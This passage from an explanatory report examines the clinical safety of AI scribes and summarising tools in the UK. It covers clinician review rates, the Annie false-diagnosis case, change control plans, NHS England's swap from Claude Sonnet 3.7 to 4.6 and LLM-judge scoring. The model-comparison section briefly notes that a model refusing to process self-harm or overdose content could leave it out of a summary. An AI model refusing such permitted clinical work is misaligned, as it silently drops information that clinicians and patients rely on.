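Reviews with flags took no longer than those without. The headline result is 79.0%, but a hazard log should probably use 60.3%, because a flagged omission stays in the record unless someone acts on the flag.

Three clinicians are too few for a firm conclusion, and people may well be more careful in an experiment than at the end of a clinic. What counts as an omission is also not always clear. Two clinicians independently labelled omissions for Bedi and colleagues, and their agreement on consultations was 0.72, where 1 is perfect. Some of the "missed" omissions may therefore be facts the reviewer would have been content to leave out.

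Flags can also add a lot of reading. The software highlighted 29% of the sentences in consultation transcripts. It highlighted 66% of the source for hospital discharge summaries, or about 236 sentences per patient.

Other figures are mixed. *For the record* cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of seven-eighths. That is much better than 50%, possibly because speech recognition mostly produces wrong words, which the reader can see. In *One note in three* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues describe a less encouraging result from a scribe vendor's study of 385 consultations in five countries. An automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the AI's notes, while unaided clinicians flagged errors in 6.2%. Some of the automated reviewer's flags may have been false alarms, so this doesn't prove that the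 clinicians missed three-quarters of the errors.

The number of errors found depends heavily on what counts as an error, so a claim that "clinicians catch 80% of errors" means little unless the log also records what the testers counted. For their own audit, Fox and colleagues put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and had AI models propose possible errors in the 565 resulting notes and then try to refute them. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. When the team rechecked a sample of the proposed errors with a more lenient instruction and changed nothing else, the share upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

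No clinician had reviewed the audited notes, so the audit measures errors before review and does not show which ones a clinician would miss. Some of these errors should be easy to catch. In one telephone consultation, the doctor said that they would normally examine the patient but could not. The scribe's note nonetheless contained a physical examination section describing the rash.

### What a catch rate does to the risk rating

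If $e$ is the share of drafts with a given error and $c$ is the share of those errors that reviewers catch and correct, the share of notes that enter the record with the error is

$$r = e(1-c)$$

The risk rating of a Major severity hazard drops from 3 to 2 only if its likelihood is Very low, which is fewer than 1% of notes on Asgari and colleagues' scale. If reviewers catch 50.4% of errors, review can lower the rating to 2 only when the error occurs in fewer than about 2% of drafts. If they catch 60.3%, the limit is about 2.5%. If the error occurs in one draft in ten, reviewers have to catch more than 90% of them.

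Clinician review is a useful second control for a model that already makes few serious errors, but on present evidence it can't justify a low residual risk rating for one that makes many.

### How reliability can weaken review

Clinicians may also catch a smaller share of errors once a product is in use. The MHRA's programme report for the Airlock's second phase warns that human oversight may be inadequate as a "fixed" safety control, because users tend to check less as a product proves accurate and becomes familiar. Workshop delegates raised this about TORTUS, whose real-world precision reached 98.9%. The MHRA expects the effect to vary between clinical fields. Where a manufacturer relies on review as a risk control, the MHRA suggests monitoring how users behave and reassessing the control if its effectiveness changes.

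The finding that clinicians check output less closely once they trust a product is expert judgement. The Airlock did not follow a group of clinicians and measure their scrutiny over time. But the mechanism is plausible, and the effect could be large. For illustration, if clinicians caught 80% of errors at first and 40% once they trusted the product, the share of errors they missed would triple, from 20% to 60%.

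| Situation | Errors in 100 drafts | Share caught | Errors corrected | Errors left in the record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At go-live | 10 | 80% | 8 | 2 |
| Better model, same scrutiny | 5 | 80% | 4 | 1 |
| Same model, less scrutiny | 10 | 40% | 4 | 6 |
| Better model, less scrutiny | 5 | 40% | 2 | 3 |

The better model makes half as many errors, but if clinician scrutiny also halves, more errors end up in the record than at go-live. A supplier could then truthfully report improved accuracy while patients became less safe.

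Manufacturers may also want to reduce review on purpose. DeepX Health, which makes an AI tool for triaging skin lesions, explored whether it could use a plan agreed in advance to phase out clinicians' confirmation of the tool's outputs. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* on post-market surveillance, delegates thought that reducing human oversight was more likely to count as a significant change, which can require reassessment by a regulator. If clinicians gradually get into the habit of not checking outputs, the risk may rise just as much, but nobody has made a change that would trigger a reassessment.

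### The comparison with human note-taking

During the Airlock's discussion of thresholds, clinicians acknowledged that they could not guarantee better than 99% accuracy in their own transcription. The MHRA therefore considers current practice in the same field to be the relevant comparison for AI.

Clinicians' own notes contain many errors. Fox and colleagues used AI models to check 98 clinician-written notes from two public research collections against the consultation transcripts, and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The British notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies each, mostly missing facts, and the American notes averaged 7.1. The standard was strict, since a good short note leaves out much of what people say. Even so, 345 of the 1,030 British discrepancies received the most serious grade.

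Studies that directly compare AI and clinician documentation have had mixed results. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, raters preferred the AI's summary in 25 of 70 cases. They found 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and apparently 12 in the clinicians'. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which raters found hallucinations in 31% of notes by the vendor's AI scribe and 20% of physicians' notes for the same encounters. They also cite a comparison of eleven AI scribes with eighteen human note-takers, in which blinded raters scored the AI notes lower on every aspect of quality. The 20% figure for physicians may look high because doctors can write down things they know from earlier visits, which raters would see as unsupported.

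A hospital deciding whether an AI scribe would make its records safer should compare the scribe with current practice. This means comparing AI drafts that have been reviewed with notes that clinicians wrote themselves. If review works well, using unreviewed drafts would make the scribe's finished records look less safe than they are, and it would not show whether review works. Errors in human notes are relevant to whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but they don't justify a team claiming a higher catch rate for review in its log.

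### The Annie case

Review failed in the case of the false diagnosis from a Class I tool, mentioned earlier. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune's *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* that a healthy London man in his mid-20s was invited to diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. At a blood test he happened to have booked for the next day, the nurse questioned the diagnosis, and the two of them looked through his record.

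They found AI-generated summaries, and the one that had introduced the diabetes was labelled as generated by Annie, a tool from Anima Health that suggests summaries and codes for documents arriving at a GP practice. It dated from around the time the man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it did not mention the tonsillitis. It described chest pain and shortness of breath from "likely angina due to coronary artery disease". It also recorded type 2 diabetes and listed several medicines with their doses, none of which was accurate. It gave the hospital as "Health Hospital", at 456 Care Road in "Health City".

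Dr Matthew Noble, speaking for the NHS, called the incident a "one-off case of human error". He said the member of staff summarising the document had spotted the mistake and started a corrected version, but got distracted and saved the original. He added that Anima only makes suggestions and that a human must review every document before the practice files it. Anima did not respond to Fortune's questions. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

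Fortune reviewed the records, so the content of the false entry is well supported. The explanation of how the review failed comes from Noble's statement. Neither he nor Anima told Fortune why the model had written the summary. One guess is that the software generated a sample document instead of misreading the real one, because the address looks like placeholder text.

The following row shows how the case might appear in a hazard log. It does not come from Anima's log or the practice's.

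| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Hazard | A GP record lists diseases and medicines that the patient does not have |
| Causes | The model writes a summary that the hospital's letter does not support; the reviewer saves the uncorrected draft |
| Potential clinical impact | Needless tests and worry; serious harm if another clinician treats the false disease or relies on the medicines list |
| Existing control | A member of staff compares the summary with the letter and corrects it before filing |
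| Risk before the incident | Major severity, very low likelihood: 2 |
| Finding from the incident | The reviewer noticed the error but saved the wrong version |
| Risk after the incident | Major severity, low likelihood: 3, until tests support a lower rating |
| Additional controls | Design: corrections overwrite the draft, so that only one version exists; the software blocks filing if the letter does not contain a diagnosis in the summary. Test: testers interrupt a correction halfway and check what the system saves |

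Review failed only at its last step. On Noble's account, the reader had already noticed the error, so training staff to read more carefully would not have helped. Removing the second version would have helped, and ISO 14971 prefers that kind of design change. The reviewer also had a source document to check against, an advantage over scribe users, who often have only memory.

"One-off" reasonably describes one practice's experience but is a poor basis for a risk rating. Suppose that one draft in 100 is badly wrong and that a reviewer saves the wrong version once in 1,000 documents. A practice that files 20,000 documents a year would then expect both errors in the same document once every five years. A thousand such practices would expect about 200 cases a year between them.

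The patient and the nurse were the last check. The Next Web reported that Healthwatch, in a warning about scribes, found that patients are often the ones who notice errors. Patients noticing errors is not a dependable control to list in a hazard log. This patient found out because a diabetes diagnosis leads to a screening invitation. The false angina diagnosis apparently led to no letter and might have stayed in his record for years.

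### Edit depth and review time

Hospitals can't watch every clinician read every note, so developers have looked for indirect signs of how carefully clinicians review them. Participants in the Airlock considered two possible signs, edit depth and review time. Edit depth is the number of changes a user makes to a draft before accepting it, and review time is how long the user takes to accept it.

NHS England tried a monitoring dashboard in a project linked to Safe Summarisation, its tool for summarising hospital stays. According to its case study for the MHRA, the dashboard collected clinicians' comments and plotted the average and standard deviation of edit depth (how much users changed each summary) across many summaries. A rise in either may mean the model has got worse, since users have to fix more. A fall in the average may mean tired users have stopped checking, or that the summaries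 have improved.

The project confirmed only one of these readings, when edit depth showed a negative effect after a change to the model. NHS England had also planned an Airlock scenario for detecting over-reliance, but dropped it because it lacked time and an established group of users. It says further studies would be needed to link a fall in edits to either fatigue or better summaries.

A fall in edits can mean that the model has improved or that clinicians are checking its output less carefully. In the table of catch rates, either change alone cuts corrections from eight to four, but one error remains if the model improves and six remain if scrutiny falls. The dashboard would look the same in both cases. Real edits are even harder to interpret because many change only the style, and a clinician may simply stop fixing the wording.

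A fall in edits could mean that the model has improved or that users are checking less. To tell which, the hospital needs to know how many errors remain after review. A second clinician could check a sample of accepted notes against the recordings or source documents. If the remaining errors have also fallen, the model has probably improved, but if they have risen, users are probably checking less.

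Review time has a clearer lower limit, since a clinician who accepts a full-page letter after five seconds has not read it. A long review is weaker evidence of reading, because the clinician may have stopped to answer the phone. Participants in the workshop on Safe Summarisation thought that scores out of five would not reveal over-reliance, and that edit depth and written comments might be needed as well. Collecting these or review times raises a privacy problem, because data about identifiable staff, and perhaps about patients, would pass through the monitoring system.

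Edit depth would also have missed the error in the Annie case. The measure compares the draft with the version the user accepts, and in that case the two were the same. A dashboard would have recorded zero edits, as it would for a perfect summary.

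## Changing the model, the prompt or the supplier after approval

Error rates, guardrail tests and clinicians' catch rates all apply to one version of a product. Conventional software usually has a version number that its maker controls, but a language model product has several parts that can change separately, and people outside the manufacturer control some of them. The table draws partly on the changes that NHS England planned for in its Safe Summarisation tool. The last column is a judgement about a typical product.

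| What can change | Who can change it | Who is likely to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foundation model version | The supplier, or the manufacturer by choosing another | The manufacturer, if it requests a fixed version; otherwise perhaps only the supplier |
| Settings, such as temperature or how much the model reasons before answering | The manufacturer, or the supplier by changing a default | The manufacturer, if it sets every value itself |
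| Prompt | The manufacturer | The manufacturer; the hospital only if somebody tells it |
| Retrieved documents | The publisher, the manufacturer or the hospital | Whoever made the change |
| Templates and typed instructions | Users | The user; the manufacturer if it keeps logs |

The foundation model is the hardest part to track. A manufacturer can often request the model by a dated version or by a general name, which the supplier assigns to whatever version it currently offers. With a general name, the model can change without the manufacturer doing anything. Companies in the AI Airlock told the MHRA that third-party models can also change how a product works in ways that are hard to trace to a single event.

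### Modification and significant change

DCB0129 and DCB0160 require the risk management process to restart after any modification, but they have no category for a prompt, or for a model that another company runs. Rewriting a prompt modifies the product in any ordinary sense, so the manufacturer should reopen the hazard log. But a manufacturer may edit prompts every week, and the standards don't specify how much of the process to repeat after a one-sentence edit.

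The standards are even less suited to a supplier replacing its model, because the supplier has no duties under them. For medical devices, IEC 62304 partly addresses this by requiring manufacturers to assess the effect when an outside component changes, but they can do so only if they know about the change.

Under device law, by contrast, a manufacturer may have to notify its Approved Body or go through a new assessment if a change is "significant" or "substantial". This principle comes from annexes to the old EU directives on which British device law is still based. The MHRA describes the framework as "fragmented, dated, and challenging to interpret consistently". Many manufacturers consult newer guidance written for the current EU regulation, although the older guidance is the relevant one in Great Britain. Approved Bodies are still working out how to apply the principle to AI, so manufacturers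 often have to ask about each case.

Even a clear improvement can be hard to classify. Panakeia took PANProfiler Colorectal, its software for analysing slides of bowel cancer tissue, to the Airlock and compared versions 1.0 and 1.1. Version 1.1 had better data quality checks and an optimised model, and it performed better. Its intended purpose, clinical claim, decision logic and risk class stayed the same. Current guidance is unclear on whether such an update is significant. A cautious manufacturer may therefore resubmit the whole product and delay an improvement, while another may release a change that needed more scrutiny.

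The Airlock's participants concluded that the type of technical change cannot by itself determine whether a change is major or minor. Replacing a foundation model might be a minor change if the new version comes from the same family and a major one if it reasons differently. Removing a clinician's confirmation step might be significant even if the model stays the same. The MHRA therefore wants the assessment to start with the intended purpose, then consider the product's clinical role, its users, its autonomy and the human checks around it. This approach is sensible, but a manufacturer still can't tell from it what to do about a reworded prompt.

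The manufacturer of a Class I device has no Approved Body to review its changes, so it decides for itself whether a change matters and updates its own technical file. The manufacturer of a scribe that is not a medical device does the same, but updates its DCB0129 safety case instead.

### How small changes add up

Numan's AI coach showed how features that are each low-risk can combine into something that looks like a medical device. Small losses of accuracy can also add up. Suppose that major omissions affect 5% of a scribe's notes at approval, and that the manufacturer updates the product every month, accepting any update that raises the previous version's rate by no more than half a percentage point. After 12 updates, the rate could be 11%, more than double the original, even though every update passed.

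The remedy is to compare each update with the approved version as well as the previous one. If the manufacturer also capped the total rise at one percentage point, the third such update would fail. NHS England took a similar approach with Safe Summarisation, using results from the first week of a two-week test period as a fixed baseline for later versions. NHS England's case study for the MHRA also lists cumulative change as a gap in current regulation, because nobody has established when a series of small changes amounts to a different product.

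A manufacturer can use a baseline to detect changes only in what the baseline measures. A summarising tool's omission rate, for example, would not show that the tool had gradually started to recommend treatments, so the manufacturer also has to compare the whole product with its stated purpose from time to time.

NHS England's prompts contain four kinds of sentence, which describe the input, set the task, limit the model's behaviour or specify the output format. Its developers are supposed to change only one kind at a time, so they can see what caused any difference. But this splits a large revision into several small ones, each of which looks less significant than the whole. The manufacturer should therefore judge the significance of the complete revision.

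### Predetermined change control plans

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a manufacturer agree on certain changes in advance. The idea comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA’s AI Airlock*. A plan sets out the changes it allows, the method for making them safely, and an assessment of their impact, including their benefits. Changes under the plan must keep the device within its intended use.

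The MHRA has published five guiding principles, which it developed with the FDA and Health Canada in 2023. Under these principles, a plan for changes should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and written with the product's whole life cycle in mind. NHS England found that the existing guidance, from the MHRA and an international forum of device regulators, was mostly designed for traditional software and lacked measures specific to language models, thresholds for accepting a change, and instructions for returning to an earlier version.

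The following entry illustrates what a usable plan might contain for one kind of prompt edit. It does not come from NHS England's plan.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Permitted change | Reword the instruction on how the summary expands abbreviations |
| Trigger | Clinicians report that the tool has misread an abbreviation |
| Evidence before release | Results on a fixed set of test records, including 300 with a recorded allergy; clinicians read a sample |
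| Acceptance criteria | No missing allergies; no rise in major errors compared with the approved version |
| Release | One ward for two weeks, then the whole hospital |
| Rollback | Restore the earlier prompt on the clinical safety officer's instruction |
| Outside the plan | Any instruction to suggest a diagnosis or treatment |

The criteria are the most useful part of this plan because the manufacturer sets them before it has an update it wants to release. Meeting them still doesn't guarantee safety. By the rule of three, an update with no failures on 300 allergy records could still have a true failure rate of up to 1%.

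A plan may allow changes that the manufacturer schedules, such as adding support for another brand of scanner, and repairs that monitoring shows are needed. In Safe Summarisation's version, the performance measures that NHS England would monitor in use also determine whether a change can go ahead. According to the MHRA, a change that misses the thresholds is blocked.

### The draft UK regulations

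When the Airlock's second phase ended in March 2026, UK regulations did not provide for these plans. The MHRA published the draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026 on the World Trade Organization's notification portal on 8 May, while it was still preparing the Airlock reports. The draft would amend the 2002 regulations for Great Britain. It covers much more than software, including implant cards and recognition of overseas approvals.

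Under the draft, PCCPs would be optional. According to Abreo (2026), in *Draft UK Medical Device Amending Regulations*, a summary for the law firm Arnold & Porter, a plan would describe the changes a manufacturer may make to its software and how it will assess them. The plan would be part of the device's technical documentation and need an Approved Body's approval. The manufacturer could then make changes within the plan without full recertification. Version control rules would link the plan to the device's unique identifier, a code that lets hospitals and regulators trace a product.

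According to Casus Consulting (2026), the manufacturer would submit the plan with its first conformity assessment, before the product goes on sale. This would avoid the usual case-by-case discussion of whether a change is significant. But the manufacturer would have to foresee its changes early, which is difficult when another company develops the next foundation model. A plan can allow the manufacturer to replace the model with a newer version from the same supplier before anyone knows how that version behaves, so the plan's safety depends almost entirely on the tests it requires.

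The MHRA collected evidence on the draft's likely impact until 19 June 2026. In May, Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026) reported that the regulations were expected to be adopted in December 2026 and to come into force in June 2027, subject to Parliament's approval.

According to the MHRA's programme report and the introduction to the change control chapter in its case study report, the PCCP provisions do not cover Class I devices. The summaries of the draft support this, because in all of them manufacturers can use a plan only if an Approved Body has approved it. Most Class I manufacturers have no Approved Body that could approve their plans.

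There may be a narrow exception for Class I software with a measuring function. MHRA's *Questionnaire on the Impacts of The Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) includes such software in a new route for products already authorised in Australia, Canada or the United States. On that route, an Approved Body would review "the appropriateness of any pre-determined change control plans". The exception wouldn't apply to an ordinary scribe, because it has no measuring function.

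The exclusion matters because Latham & Watkins expect most software devices to remain in Class I under the draft. Class I manufacturers can already change their products without an Approved Body's consent, so the exclusion doesn't restrict them further. But it means their customers miss out on having an outsider check the manufacturer's criteria for change. NHS England intends to self-certify Safe Summarisation as a Class I device, so it tested a mechanism that the draft would probably not let it use. A Class I manufacturer could still write the same kind of plan voluntarily and include it in its DCB0129 safety case.

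### How Safe Summarisation works

Safe Summarisation runs on the NHS Federated Data Platform, which connects data from different NHS systems. A clinician picks a patient's hospital admission from a list and asks for a draft summary. The tool takes the clinical notes from the patient record and processes them in two stages. First, a language model extracts word-for-word quotes for each of four sections: what the patient reported, what staff observed, their assessment and the plan. Further calls to a model then turn each section's quotes into a summary.

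Ordinary software checks the extracted quotes by matching them against the notes. This is a strong control against invented quotes because it works the same way every time. It can't detect quotes the model missed, and it doesn't check the model's summary of the quotes. For the summary, the tool relies on instructions in the prompt, on the model criticising and correcting its own work, and on a separate call that lists points for the user to check.

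The user sees the summary and those points beside the original notes, and can accept each section, send it for editing or have a clinician rewrite it from scratch.

NHS England tested changes to the tool in a virtual hospital environment, using synthetic notes. Clinicians reviewed the notes in two rounds and then at a workshop. They found that some types of note were missing, the notes were too long and some abbreviations were unrealistic. The notes also did not record that staff had ruled out warning symptoms, and some sepsis admissions had no identified cause. The developers changed the software that generated the notes to address these problems.

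### Swapping Claude Sonnet 3.7 for 4.6

In the first test, NHS England replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its plan allowed a swap if the old model had a technical problem or was losing its supplier's support, or if a newer one performed better.

Before running the new model, the team compared it with the old one on paper and rated the differences. "Low" meant that the team expected no unusual variation, and "monitor" meant that it recommended targeted tests. The highest rating, "key diff", would have required the team to validate the tool again before deployment.

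| Factor | Extracting quotes | Writing the summary | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training objective | Low | Low | The supplier had refined the same general approach |
| Size and architecture | Low | Low | The main improvements were for coding, long-term planning and computer use |
| Depth of reasoning | Monitor, or low if fixed | Monitor, or low if fixed | The newer model's reasoning effort is adjustable |
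| Use of long inputs | Low | Monitor | The older model might favour quotes near the end of a list |
| Ability to act independently | Low | Low | The tool does not use this ability |
| Safety training | Monitor | Monitor | The newer model refuses fewer requests |

A supplier's policy on safety training can create a clinical hazard, because a model that refuses to process a description of self-harm or an overdose may leave it out of the summary. The newer model should do this less often, but it might also extract material that clinicians had never reviewed in the tool's outputs. NHS England proposed running both models on notes with this kind of content and comparing the quotes they extract.

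The team also considered performance on general benchmarks but warned against using it to claim that two models are equivalent. Models with similar scores may still summarise the same patient differently.

The team then ran Sonnet 4.6 on two weeks of synthetic notes and compared its scores with those of Sonnet 3.7. A language model gave each section of a summary five scores:

- groundedness, the share of sentences that the notes support
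- completeness, the share of necessary points that the summary covers
- conciseness
- readability
- toxicity, meaning abusive or demeaning language

A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compared the two models' scores. For each possible score $x$, the test finds the share $F(x)$ of summaries that scored $x$ or less. It then takes the largest gap between the two models:

$$D = \max_x \left|F_{3.7}(x) - F_{4.6}(x)\right|$$

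If 30% of the old model's summaries scored 0.8 or less for readability, compared with 45% of the new model's, the gap at that score would be 0.15. The test checks whether the largest gap at any score is bigger than chance would usually produce.

Completeness and conciseness improved significantly with Sonnet 4.6, while readability fell. The other scores did not change significantly. NHS England had not expected readability to fall, so it looked at some of the summaries and the judge's reasons. The new model tended to include more information, and the judge's criticisms included missing headings and instructions that were "precise but packed together".

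The fall in the score may not matter much to doctors. NHS England had instructed the judge to assume a reader without clinical training, so medical terms lowered the score, but most of the tool's main users are clinicians. The fall could matter more to patients, who are among the intended readers of the discharge summaries.

### Whether the swap passed

NHS England had set four criteria in advance: no score should be significantly worse, groundedness and completeness should both improve significantly, clinicians should find no safety concerns, and the risk under ISO 14971 should not rise. The swap failed the first two criteria because readability was significantly worse and groundedness did not significantly improve.

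The case study nevertheless presents the result as a success for monitoring, because the scores detected the change and people could then interpret it. That is a fair conclusion about the measuring system. But if a failed criterion blocks a change, as the plan's rules suggest, this change should have been blocked. If reviewers can instead waive the criterion after seeing the result, the plan is not fully "predetermined". A better plan would have specified how much readability the team would accept losing for a given gain in completeness.

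The criterion of "no score significantly worse" is also easier to pass with a small test. With 100 summaries from each model, the gap $D$ has to exceed about 0.19 to be significant at the usual 95% level. With 1,000 from each, about 0.06 is enough. The readability gap of 0.15 in the example would pass the smaller test and fail the larger one. A manufacturer should have to show that any deterioration is smaller than a stated limit, which requires a large enough test. Testing several scores also makes false alarms more likely. With five independent scores, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will appear to have changed when none has.

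The test also compares whole groups of scores, not the two summaries of each patient. Suppose the old model omits one patient's allergy and the new model includes it but omits another patient's. The two sets of scores could be identical, so $D$ would be zero, although the second patient is now at risk. Because both models summarised the same notes, it would be easy to compare their summaries patient by patient as well.

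### The 49-question check

NHS England based a second measure of completeness on facts that clinicians would look for. The clinicians read synthetic records and derived 49 questions that a good summary should answer. The questions covered topics such as the patient's allergies, the medicines prescribed at discharge and what the GP needed to do next.

A language model answered each question twice, first from the original notes and then from the summary. Software scored how closely the two answers agreed in meaning. A score above 0.7 counted as strong agreement, and 0.4 to 0.7 as a partial match. A lower score meant that the summary had probably lost information or contained a hallucination, and that a person should examine it. If the notes contained an answer and the summary did not, the score was zero.

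Checking which questions a summary answers is more useful than asking a judge whether it seems complete, because a reviewer can see which fact is missing. Grouping the results by question would also show developers whether the tool often omits allergies, for example. The overall score is less useful, because a summary that omits a penicillin allergy but answers the other 48 questions perfectly still scores 48/49, or about 0.98. Allergies and discharge medicines should therefore have their own pass marks.

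As with SmartGuideline's answers, a score for similar meaning can stay high when a "not" has been dropped. If the model overlooks a fact in both the notes and the summary, the two answers will match.

### Two personas and 500 repeat runs

In a second test, NHS England kept the model unchanged and added a short role description to the start of the summarising prompt. One version described a senior consultant physician who should use accurate medical terms and be "concise but comprehensive". The other described an administrative assistant without medical training who should write in plain everyday language.

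The consultant prompt raised the completeness score, and the assistant prompt raised the readability score. NHS England had also expected the consultant prompt to make summaries more concise, but the improvement was not statistically significant. None of the other scores changed significantly.

So a few sentences about an imaginary author changed how much clinical information reached the summary, which is consistent with the prompt experiments by Asgari and colleagues. NHS England concludes that prompts may need version control and testing as rigorous as a change of model would. This seems right for a hazard log. An edit meant only to improve the tone should still be tested for omissions.

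The team then put the same set of notes through the summariser and the judge 500 times to see how much the scores varied when nothing changed. Groundedness stayed at 1.0 and toxicity at 0.0. Readability and conciseness scores were usually high but occasionally much lower. Completeness scores varied widely and did not cluster around any one value.

A single completeness score is therefore weak evidence about a summary. The improvement with Sonnet 4.6 is still meaningful, because random variation affects both models and usually hides a real difference instead of creating one. But a result of "no significant change" in completeness is much less reassuring. NHS England decided that the score was probably inadequate and turned to the 49 questions.

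The repeat runs don't show how much of the variation came from the summariser and how much from the judge, because both ran afresh each time. If the judge gave different scores to similar summaries, the problem is measurement. If the summaries differed, one patient's summary might include an important fact on one run and omit it on the next, which is a clinical hazard. Scoring a single summary 500 times would show how much variation comes from the judge.

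The perfect groundedness score also needs checking. NHS England takes it as a sign that the guardrails were working, which may be true, but a judge that rarely flags unsupported statements would produce the same score. The team could test this by adding known false sentences to some summaries and counting how many the judge detects.

NHS England suggests generating several summaries and choosing the best, if the cost is acceptable. The choice would presumably depend on the same kind of judge, which would still miss the same problems.

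### How much the tests establish

NHS England calls its framework "plausible and internally consistent, rather than proven in live conditions". The tests did not use real patient notes, involve clinicians working under time pressure or cover deployment across several hospitals. Real notes contain contradictions, copied text and local abbreviations that synthetic notes may not reproduce, even when clinicians have corrected the synthetic notes.

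The judge is a more serious limitation. Nobody had adjusted its scores to match those of clinicians, and it was Claude 3.7, the model that wrote the baseline summaries. Language models may give higher scores to text that resembles their own. If so, the improvement in completeness is more convincing, because the judge scored its successor higher despite this bias, and the fall in readability is less convincing. Using related models to write and to judge can also hide errors that they share, and NHS England suspects this is partly why its drift test failed to detect a new disease.

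The team also did not measure how severe the errors were or test for bias against groups of patients. Its baseline scored only whole summaries, although the software could have examined the assessment and plan sections separately. The team had expected more dangerous errors in those sections because of Asgari and colleagues' results. It therefore can't say whether Sonnet 4.6 made fewer harmful mistakes than Sonnet 3.7. The new model's longer answers make this harder to judge, because the groundedness score is a percentage of sentences. If a summary grows from 20 sentences to 30 and still contains one false statement, its score rises from 95% to about 97% even though the danger to the patient is the same.

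The evidence suggests that automated tests can show when a new model or prompt has changed a tool's output, but clinicians still have to decide whether the change is safe.

### Fixing a version or accepting updates

A manufacturer can avoid unexpected model swaps by pinning the version, which means requesting the same dated release of the foundation model until it chooses to change releases. NHS England planned to do this and to log the version used. Pinning keeps the test evidence relevant for longer. It also fits the DCB standards better, because the manufacturer decides when to change versions, and each change has a date and a person responsible for reopening the hazard log.

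A model pinned to one version can still give different outputs for the same input, users can still change templates, and hospitals can start using new terms or treating different patients. Pinning also leaves the model's known faults in place. The MHRA warns that an AI system may become less safe if its manufacturer can't update it efficiently as conditions and clinical knowledge change.

A manufacturer that accepts model updates automatically gets improvements sooner and with less work, but its safety case may describe a model that is no longer running. When doctors start reporting omissions, the manufacturer may not know whether the model, the prompt or the patients changed. In NHS England's related project, one model change made summaries worse. This showed in how much clinicians edited them, but by then clinicians were already correcting the results.

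For clinical use, pinning the model version seems clearly better, provided that the manufacturer regularly tests newer versions. The manufacturer can run them in silent mode, which NHS England included in its goals for controlled deployment. The new model processes the same notes as the old one, but clinicians don't see its summaries until it has passed testing.

A manufacturer can use a pinned version only while the supplier offers it. When the supplier retires the model, the manufacturer has to switch by the supplier's deadline, even if the replacement isn't ready. It then can't roll back to the old model, which would have been its simplest safety measure. It should therefore finish testing the replacement while both versions are available and keep the old one in reserve for the first weeks of live use.

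A supplier can also retire the model used as the judge. If NHS England replaced Claude 3.7 as its judge, it could no longer tell directly whether a change in scores came from the summaries or from the new judge. Keeping a set of old summaries with clinicians' ratings would let it test each new judge against the same ratings.

A manufacturer can reduce its dependence on the supplier by running its own copy of a model whose weights are public. No supplier can then withdraw the model, but the manufacturer must host and secure it itself. It can also keep a second supplier ready, although the second model would need its own tests. NHS England considers switching between models in one supplier's family much less risky than moving to another provider, whose model may differ in training, safety rules and use of long inputs.

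If no replacement meets the manufacturer's criteria before the supplier retires the current model, the manufacturer has to suspend the tool or release a model that failed those criteria. NHS England's plan allows a temporary return to summaries written by staff when quality falls. This would also work after a model is retired, as long as the hospital still has enough staff with time to write the summaries.

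## Monitoring a language model in use

A change plan covers changes a manufacturer decides to make. A language model product can also get worse without any such decision, for example because a clinic starts to see different patients or staff begin using a new abbreviation. Engineers call this drift, meaning a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or performance. (Tortus AI used the word more narrowly, for text outside its scribe's purpose.) Noticing drift requires continued measurement, and who must do this depends partly on whether the product is a medical device.

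### Who has to monitor what

Post-market surveillance is the manufacturer's legal duty to monitor a medical device once it is in use. New rules for Great Britain came into force on 16 June 2025, according to the MHRA. They form Part 4A of the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 and cover every class of device, including a self-certified Class I scribe. BSI (2025), an Approved Body, notes that the rules apply whether a device carries the British UKCA mark or the European CE mark.

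The MHRA's *Are you prepared for post-market surveillance* (2025) describes surveillance as "ongoing proactive monitoring", so a manufacturer cannot just wait for complaints. According to Digital Health's *MHRA issues guidance on medical device surveillance regulation* (2025), the manufacturer needs a surveillance plan and system proportionate to the device's risk, and must keep its records for at least ten years. According to Bird & Bird's *Medical devices in the UK*, it must use the system to look for trends in incidents and ways to make the device safer, and update its technical documentation with the results.

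Casus Consulting's *UK MHRA Post-Market Surveillance (PMS) legislation laid in Parliament* lists the deadlines for reporting serious incidents. After becoming aware of an incident, the manufacturer has 2 days to report it if it is a serious public health threat, 10 days if it is a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health, and 15 days if it is any other serious incident. The manufacturer must also report statistically significant trends.

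The MHRA does not tell manufacturers how to monitor specific measures such as drift, but expects them to address the risks that matter for the device's purpose. In its case study for the MHRA, Tortus AI complains that scribe makers have no standard expectation to meet, such as reporting a hallucination rate. One company could therefore score every note while another mostly reads its support emails, and outsiders might not notice the difference until there is a serious incident.

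For products outside device law, the duty to monitor comes from the DCB standards.

| Who | Source of the duty | Main tasks | Who outside sees the results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturer of a medical device | Part 4A, plus DCB0129 in England | Run a surveillance plan, look for trends, report serious incidents by the deadline | The MHRA, for reportable events; an Approved Body, above Class I |
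| Manufacturer of a product that is not a device | DCB0129 | Collect and review incidents and concerns, and decide whether the safety case still holds | No regulator routinely |
| Hospital or practice | DCB0160 | Do the same for its own setting, whether or not the product is a device | No regulator routinely |

The DCB standards have no equivalent of the two-, ten- and 15-day deadlines. Where both sets of rules apply, the boundary between them is not always clear. Participants in a February 2026 workshop thought that the DCB standards put strong duties on deployers and that device law has a different emphasis. According to the MHRA's report of the discussion, this left them unsure who should be responsible for keeping a service running when its AI fails.

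### What happens to one wrong summary

A patient's hospital notes might record that doctors paused an anticoagulant until a scan the following week, but the tool that drafts the discharge summary writes that they stopped it. A GP who relies on the summary would not restart the drug, and the patient could have a stroke.

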